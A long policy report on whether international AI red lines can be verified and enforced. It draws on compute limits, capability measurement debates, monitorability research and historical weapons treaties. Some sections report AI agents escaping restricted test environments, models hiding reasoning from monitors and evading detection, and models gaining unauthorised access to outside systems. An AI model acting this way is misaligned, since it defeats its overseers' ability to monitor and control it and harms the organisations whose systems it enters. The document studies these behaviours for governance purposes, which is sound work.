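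Developers also get more and more of a model's ability from work done after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this could make regulation more diffuse and complex, and suggests that regulators look for new technical bottlenecks to monitor. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but accept that agreements may eventually have to cover later training and the use of finished models. Baker and colleagues caution that even if inspectors can verify perfectly that a developer stayed below a limit on the number of calculations, someone still has to show that the limit is related to the danger.

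### A proposal to limit ability directly

A limit on what models can do would avoid this problem if anyone could measure what they can do. In late 2026 two leading developers argued publicly about how to measure it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that society limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on a series of thresholds and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared because cautious companies otherwise fall behind. They say OpenAI lost ground to competitors in September,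 when an agent broke out of a restricted test environment and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a common yardstick, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and at one in two it would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores.

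The proposal lacks most of what enforcing a red line requires. Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. It could still give governments a number to build on.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the objections.

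Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

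Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure very easily. In Kaplan's view, a limit on pretraining would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and some evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a badly chosen limit could make AI more dangerous even if every company obeyed it.

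Other evidence supports the first objection. thezvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have let GPT-5.2 through. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this gap using open-weight models. Among those with similar perplexity, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best public models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap forced them to focus entirely on later stages of training.

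Halving the speed of progress would still help a government that wants time to build safeguards. But it would not be a red line, because a model could keep approaching the forbidden ability without crossing the limit.

As thezvi notes, perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on how each company divides text into pieces and on its training data. An outside inspector would need each company's model as it was before reinforcement learning, and test material that none of the companies had trained on. OpenAI measured its models on its own code and admits that the sample was small.

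Kaplan would track three more things: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what governments fear but would be harder for outsiders to check. Measuring how much AI speeds up a company's research, for instance, requires records that only the company has.

### What outside reviewers can establish

METR has tried to check claims of this kind. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause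 a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a regulator could not rely on such goodwill. An inspector from a rival country would want far more access and would be less likely to get it.

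More access did produce a more specific result. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If well-informed reviewers cannot tell after several months whether a model crossed a threshold, an international body would struggle to prove a violation to a government that denied it.

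A foreign evaluator would also need to know it was testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a secure area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. Basic versions of this technology should be available soon, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Scher and Thiergart also consider the science of evaluation too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

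Part of that difficulty is statistical. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 times whether it is human and gets no false answer. The tester can be 95 percent confident only that the model lies in fewer than about 3 conversations in 1,000. Over 10 million such conversations, a rate just below that could mean almost 30,000 lies. Regulators could accept this for impersonation and rely on complaints to find the lies that testing misses. But even a failure rate of one in a million could be too high for a model that might escape human control, and no affordable number of tests would rule out a rate that low.

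### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

A test also reveals little if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Developers therefore monitor models in use, often with a second AI that reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

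In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the results:

- Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that take about 6 minutes.
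- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they found this hard to keep up over very long texts.
- Researchers told models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected environment, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent.

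Several details make the last figure less alarming. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. Researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Finally, the models were following instructions, so the results show what models can do but not how often they do it unprompted.

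The trend still matters a great deal for capability-based lines. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect a plan before the model acts on it, but not if the model no longer needs to write the plan down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, and mentions an incident during the institute's own testing. The findings are also relevant to OpenAI's proposal, which would base its first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. If companies applied that criterion strictly, the first threshold might not be far above the capabilities of their current models.

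### Why most alarms can be false

For use-based lines, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms, because lawful uses of AI vastly outnumber forbidden ones. Suppose a regulator has a test that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags only 1 percent of lawful uses, and that one use in 1,000 is a violation. Among a million uses, the test would catch 900 of the 1,000 violations but also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 lawful uses. Only about 8 percent of its 10,890 alarms would be correct.

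This is the base-rate problem, in which even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. If one use in ten were a violation, 91 percent of the same test's alarms would be correct. A regulator could reduce false alarms by running a second test on the flagged cases. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 810 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, so 89 percent would be correct. But the two tests together would miss 190 of the 1,000 violations, and tests that look for similar signs would probably make similar mistakes.

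Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. The scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and an AI model reviewed those. The only incidents it classified as serious were the same four. Most of the flags were not false alarms, because the scan looked only for internet access, but no human team could have read all the flagged transcripts.

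The company had found three of the incidents in July, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth because that search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Inspectors could miss the undeclared data centre for the same reason, because it would not be on the list of sites they check.

An AI company can search its own transcripts, but a government that searched everyone's would be reading a large share of its citizens' private conversations. Enforcing red lines this way would conflict with the one against mass surveillance. For most use-based lines, regulators do better to test products before sale, as the EU's new ban on intimate images allows, and to investigate complaints, which are much more likely to involve violations than uses in general. Social scoring hardly raises the base-rate problem, because only a few public authorities would run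 such systems and the people affected by their decisions could complain, at least in countries where complaining is safe.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In military uses, establishing AI's role in a suspicious event is harder than finding the event. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that includes AI, and it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

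The companies involved have not settled the question. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

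If a red line required meaningful human control over every attack, an investigator would have to find out whether Maven or a person suggested the school as a target, what information the system displayed, who approved the strike, and how long that person spent on it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers may have worked at once, so the pace alone does not show that anybody approved targets without checking them. If an officer trusted an old database entry that AI had merely passed on, the cause might be poor record-keeping, a problem armies had long before AI. If the officer approved whatever the system proposed, human control may have been only nominal. The investigator could not distinguish these two cases from the number of deaths or from satellite pictures of the ruins.

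The evidence that could show what happened is in logs and testimony that the American armed forces control. Outsiders still do not know what happened, even though the United States has a free press and an elected legislature, and they would probably learn less from a more secretive government. A treaty could require armed forces to record what an AI system recommended, who approved it and when, and to preserve the records after any strike that kills civilians. That would help honest governments investigate themselves, but other countries would have little way to confirm that the records were complete. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be even harder to verify, because the proof is inside command systems that no nuclear power is likely to open to a rival.

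### How the red lines compare

| Red line | Main evidence | How well outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs of about 10²⁶ calculations or more | Chips, power, buildings and staff | Fairly well at declared sites if inspectors have access; less well at undeclared ones |
| Training runs of about 10²⁴ calculations | The same, but from a few hundred chips | Moderately now, and less well each year as training needs fewer chips |
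| Research towards superintelligence | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Poorly |
| Dangerous abilities, such as self-copying or help with weapons | Tests of the model and monitoring of its use | Partly, and only with the developer's cooperation; monitoring is getting harder |
| AI that poses as a human | Product tests and complaints | Fairly well for products on sale; poorly for individual fraudsters |
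| Social scoring by governments | Official decisions and complaints | Well in open societies; poorly in closed ones |
| Attacks without meaningful human control | Military logs and testimony | Poorly, even after a strike that everyone knows about |
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | The design of command systems | Hardly at all |

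## What earlier international bans show about compliance and punishment

The prospect of being caught does not deter a government that expects no consequences. The record of earlier treaties is the best evidence of how often violations had consequences and whether those consequences changed anyone's behaviour.

### What treaties achieve on average

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first synthesis of statistical research on whether treaties work. The project took ten years, according to Hoffman on Democracy Without Borders. The team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, only about 82 of them gave enough detail to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

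In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some may have done harm. The analysis linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

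Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help. These mechanisms let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Verification is still necessary, because violations must be found before anyone can penalise them. But these results suggest that inspections achieve little without a penalty behind them, and give reason to doubt that an AI agency could uphold a red line just by gathering and sharing information.

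Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, Poirier told Nautilus. One likely reason is that their members gain directly from keeping them. Treaties negotiated by a handful of countries also did better than those with many members, which is mildly encouraging for plans to start with a small coalition. Studies found larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force, so the attention and contacts that negotiations bring may matter more than the legal text.

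These averages are a poor guide to any particular red line. The 53 treaties in the analysis, out of more than 250,000 in existence, are ones that someone had already chosen to study statistically. Governments also choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept, so treaties with enforcement mechanisms may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not observe. To compare outcomes as different as migration and health, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty, so a small effect can look as strong as a much larger one if it was measured in a larger study. Weapons bans are especially hard to study this way, because success means that something does not happen, and when nearly every state has joined a ban, few non-members are left for comparison.

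### Why some weapons bans last

Case studies can fill part of that gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares attempts since antiquity to restrict weapons. The paper counts an agreement as successful if it restrained what states did, even if some broke it.

In this account, a ban requires that states want restraint and that conditions make it feasible. States are most willing to give up weapons that seem horrible and are not very useful, but usefulness matters more than horror. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because they are decisive. Restraint is feasible when the line is clear, armies can respect it in practice, rivals can see whether they do, and only a few states have to agree.

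Complete bans have generally lasted better than rules about when an army may use a weapon. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities without giving up submarines or bombers. Both attempts failed in wartime, when commanders found the limits impractical. Even a clear ban can leave a loophole if it defines the technology too narrowly. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 and argued that this was legal.

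CNAS finds that a treaty's legal status makes little or no difference to whether states respect it, and puts much more weight on the fear of retaliation. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind, while Bashar al-Assad used gas on Syrians who could not retaliate the same way. This finding is compatible with Poirier and Hoffman's result about formal penalties, because retaliation is also a penalty, though it needs no court. However, CNAS's evidence depends on judgement, since it chose and classified the cases itself. It also warns that some agreements succeed only for a time.

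### Six bans compared

| Ban | Clarity of the line | Detection | Gain from cheating | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Clear in purpose, but defensive research looks similar | No inspectors | Large, if rivals have disarmed | None to speak of |
| Chemical weapons | Clear | Inspections, and investigations after attacks | Large against people who cannot retaliate | Threats of force, air strikes and loss of voting rights |
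| Nuclear weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Clear for bombs, less so for enriching uranium | Inspectors, who work best at declared sites | Very large | Sanctions, sabotage and bombing |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Clear, substance by substance | National reports and measurements of the air | Small for states, larger for factories | Help and pressure for members, trade limits for outsiders |
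| Landmines | Clear, with exceptions in the definitions | National reports | Moderate, and higher for a country that fears invasion | Mostly criticism |
| Blinding lasers | Narrow and clear | No inspectors | Small | No major violation has tested it |

### Violations that stayed secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop or hold germs and toxins except in types and quantities that peaceful work can justify. It bans a purpose rather than a list of germs, so it has not gone out of date. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the Convention does not mention synthetic biology but still applies to it, because the principles of international law generally hold whatever the technology.

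A ban on a purpose is hard to verify because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and the Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's true scale only after a leading scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the Convention took effect.

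No one imposed a serious penalty. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The case also gives less reason to hope that employees will expose a secret AI project, because so many people kept this one quiet for so long. Some of those involved later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but only if the Soviet leadership had agreed to them at its own sites.

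In the 1980s Iraq deceived IAEA inspectors, who checked the nuclear sites it had declared while it worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives its inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that, for each of three types of nuclear treaty, the strongest widely applied verification system has had no known major failure, while weaker earlier systems failed significantly. The paper concludes that this record supports qualified optimism about agreements on AI development that needs a great deal of computing. Caution is warranted because a successful deception would not be among the known failures.

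Iraq also shows the risk of punishing a state for an offence it is no longer committing, because a government that expects punishment whether or not it complies has little reason to comply. The Security Council kept severe sanctions on Iraq through the 1990s, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded it over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

### Violations that everyone knew about

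**Syria.** In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States instead agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its stockpile. The Security Council endorsed the plan in resolution 2118. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had to report on the plan every month since, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

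Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid some of its weapons and went on using gas. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW inquiry into who was responsible for the attacks. In 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto there, voted to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Newsday reports that no member had been punished this way before. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes the suspension as largely symbolic.

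The suspension did not change Assad's policy. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate. In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from 67 states, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW. A month later OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The suspension may have done more good under the new government than under Assad, because the new government could regain Syria's rights by cooperating.

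Syria's violations caused terrible suffering, but they did not end the wider ban on chemical weapons or lead other armies to take up gas again. Almost every state belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

**North Korea.** Detection worked in 1992, when the IAEA's samples did not match what North Korea had declared about its plutonium. After a decade of crises and deals, the country announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006 and five more by 2017, despite repeated Security Council sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Attacking North Korea's reactors was very risky because it could threaten Seoul with artillery, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The treaty also let North Korea leave with everything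 it had built, whereas MIRI's draft would not let a departing member keep its large chip clusters running.

Other states have tried force against Iran, with mixed results. Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

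The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year but has never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

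The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran has a legal obligation to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran blames its attackers for the disruption, and its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to state-run Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has an obvious interest in this argument, but attackers struck its nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026, so it may fear, as Iraq did in the 1990s, that inspectors' findings will help its enemies.

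The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left the rest of the world knowing less about what remains. That loss of knowledge is a serious drawback for MIRI's treaty and for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, both of which keep bombing in reserve for AI. An air strike can wreck a data centre, but copies of a model and the engineers who built it may survive, and the attackers would probably find it much harder to locate them.

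### Bans that mostly held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most successful of the six bans. It has phased out about 98 percent of the substances it covers, and every UN member has joined. The Protocol forbids members to trade in these chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. A fund paid for developing countries to switch to substitutes. Large chemical companies had substitutes to sell, which made the ban far less costly for them.

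Some producers still broke the rules. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although members had reported almost no production since 2010. The following year, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened inspections, and emissions soon fell without anyone imposing sanctions. The violators were factories rather than the state, and the government had little to gain by protecting them once outsiders had strong evidence. Chayes and Chayes would expect openness and pressure to solve such a problem.

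States banned blinding lasers pre-emptively in 1995, before such weapons had become common in their armies. CNAS considers the ban a notable success and attributes this partly to its narrow scope. It forbids lasers intended to blind people permanently but allows "dazzlers", which blind them only briefly, so armies gave up little. Because the ban depends on a weapon's purpose, it has not become obsolete as lasers have changed, and CNAS recommends the same approach for other new technologies. The ban shows that pre-emptive bans can work, but it is weak evidence about weapons that armies badly want.

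The 1997 treaty banning landmines gained more than 160 members, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and CNAS still judged it largely successful in 2022. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five countries near Russia reconsidered their membership. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 and had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, under which a member's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war.

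The five countries that left did so legally, using the treaty's six-month exit, and other members could do little except criticise them. They left because Russia, the neighbour they feared, had never accepted the ban. If Russia also stayed outside a coalition's red line on autonomous weapons, members would have the same reason to leave, and the same countries would probably be the ones to consider it.

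### Who can punish a violator

The Security Council has the strongest powers. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can authorise force and impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. Chesterman thinks an AI emergency could be serious enough to justify this, and notes that the Council has relied on the IAEA's expertise over Iraq, North Korea and Iran. But such a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. These states use the veto to protect themselves as well as their allies. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with an International Court of Justice judgment against it over its support for rebels in Nicaragua.

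The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the UN Security Council veto. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking its commitments, earlier UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise it. An AI treaty could include a similar mechanism, but the United States and China would probably accept it much more readily for other countries than for themselves.

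Governments can also act without the Council. They are usually free to stop trading with a country, freeze its assets or expel its diplomats, unless a treaty forbids it. Even then, international law allows a state injured by a violation to take countermeasures, which means temporarily breaking its own obligations to the violator to make it comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when the violator complies. Lawyers disagree about whether states not injured by the violation may take countermeasures too. This could matter a lot for AI, because a forbidden training run may injure nobody until long after it has finished. A treaty could settle the question by stating that any member may respond to any violation.

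Export controls, by contrast, can work before a violation. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal arrangement, has coordinated limits on exports that could help a country make chemical weapons, and it later extended them to biological weapons. Advanced AI chips suit this approach unusually well because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. But a country that loses access has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, so the controls may weaken over time.

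None of these measures is likely to force a permanent member of the Security Council to stop something it considers vital. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it vetoed the Security Council's response. Western governments then froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut it off from advanced chips, but Russia was still fighting three years later. In 2023 the OPCW's members declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, which was embarrassing but did it little harm.

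The leading AI powers would be even harder to punish. When the United States imposed trade measures on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that many industries depend on, and both governments then suspended some of their restrictions. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory use that dependence to enforce a red line, but they rely on American military protection and would try only if they were desperate.

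States are left with reciprocity, which they generally rely on to enforce arms control, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). If the United States or China crossed a red line, the most credible penalty would probably be that the other would cross it too.

### Which AI red lines resemble which bans

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would most resemble the ban on blinding lasers. It would prohibit one narrow use of a technology, and most nuclear powers would lose little by complying. Neither ban has inspectors. Soldiers blinded by lasers would be evidence of a violation, but outsiders might not discover an automated launch system until it failed.

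Limits on very large training runs have some of the advantages of the nuclear and ozone treaties, because the runs require physical goods that come from a few suppliers and that governments can deny to outsiders. But the Montreal Protocol is too encouraging a precedent for two reasons. Chemical companies could sell a substitute for CFCs, while an AI company that gives up its most capable model has nothing equivalent to offer. CFC-11 also spread through the air, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect illegal production in China, whereas a training run leaves no such trace in neighbouring countries.

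Restrictions on AI research, or on abilities that a small team can add to a model, are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. Permitted and forbidden work look alike, the sites can be small, and detecting violations may depend on a defector.

A ban on autonomous weapons would share several features with the bans that failed. The weapons could give armies real advantages, many countries can build them, and a requirement of "meaningful human control" would govern how armies use them rather than remove them from arsenals. Compliance is also harder to verify than with missiles, since an autonomous drone may look the same as a remotely piloted one. CNAS warns that even if inspectors could examine the software, a state could update it after they left.

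CNAS suggests limiting something that outsiders can see instead. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Several Cold War treaties did this with missiles, banning or limiting whole classes rather than only those that carried nuclear warheads. The rule would be much easier to check, but armies would have to give up more weapons. Few governments would probably accept it now that both sides in the war in Ukraine have relied heavily on small piloted drones.

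AI itself is too broad a category to ban. CNAS compares a pledge of "no AI" to states agreeing on "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. The comparison also gives some hope, because governments of that period could easily define a submarine or an exploding bullet, even though both came out of general-purpose industrial technologies. Most of the Global Call's red lines are similarly specific, but several still lack a definition as clear as "no gas".

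The older cases are least helpful on speed of response and on the worst outcomes. Four years passed between the attacks on Latamenah and Syria's suspension. At the rate MIRI's draft assumes, the computing needed for a given AI ability would fall 81-fold in that time, so by the time anyone responded, thousands of companies might be able to build a model that only a few could build when the violation occurred. The chemical and nuclear bans could also survive a violation, as the ban on gas did after Assad used it and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did after North Korea left.

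A ban on uncontrollable AI might not get that chance, and it would also lack the threat of retaliation in kind, which did most to restrain armies in the past. Britain answered German gas attacks with gas of its own, but building a second uncontrollable AI system would not protect a country from the first. Governments enforcing the ban would therefore need a different penalty, and would have to apply it before the system was finished.

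## How far governments have gone in negotiations

No international agreement on AI contains a penalty of that kind. Governments have negotiated longest about autonomous weapons, and those talks are the best available evidence of how an attempt at a broader treaty might go.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. In November 2013 its parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts began meeting informally the next year. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles don't prohibit any weapon. In 2021 the parties failed to agree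 to negotiate a treaty, and the expert group continued its discussions.

Progress has been slow largely because the CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. Even if each were 99 percent likely to accept a proposal, and decided independently of the others, all 128 would accept it only 28 percent of the time. But military powers take part because nobody can outvote them, and a ban is more likely to restrain their armies if they have accepted it. The parties banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995, though their armies gave up little.

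At the Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the conference from authorising treaty negotiations. The parties instead gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding until the draft is finished.

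A large majority of states seems to have wanted more. The usual figure, 98, comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign published halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A government open to negotiating may still reject the result, so the number of firm supporters is probably lower.

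Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted. Drafting the instrument itself is an advance, because the experts' previous task was only to formulate elements of a possible one. But in 2028 a single state can still insist that the text be voluntary, and by then many more armies may depend on the weapons.

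### The dispute over existing law

Russia argued at the conference that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It also raised procedural objections and cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. In earlier sessions American officials had argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more precise.

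The argument from existing law has some merit. Armies must already distinguish combatants from civilians, and they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A weapon that nobody can use within these rules is illegal whether or not it contains AI.

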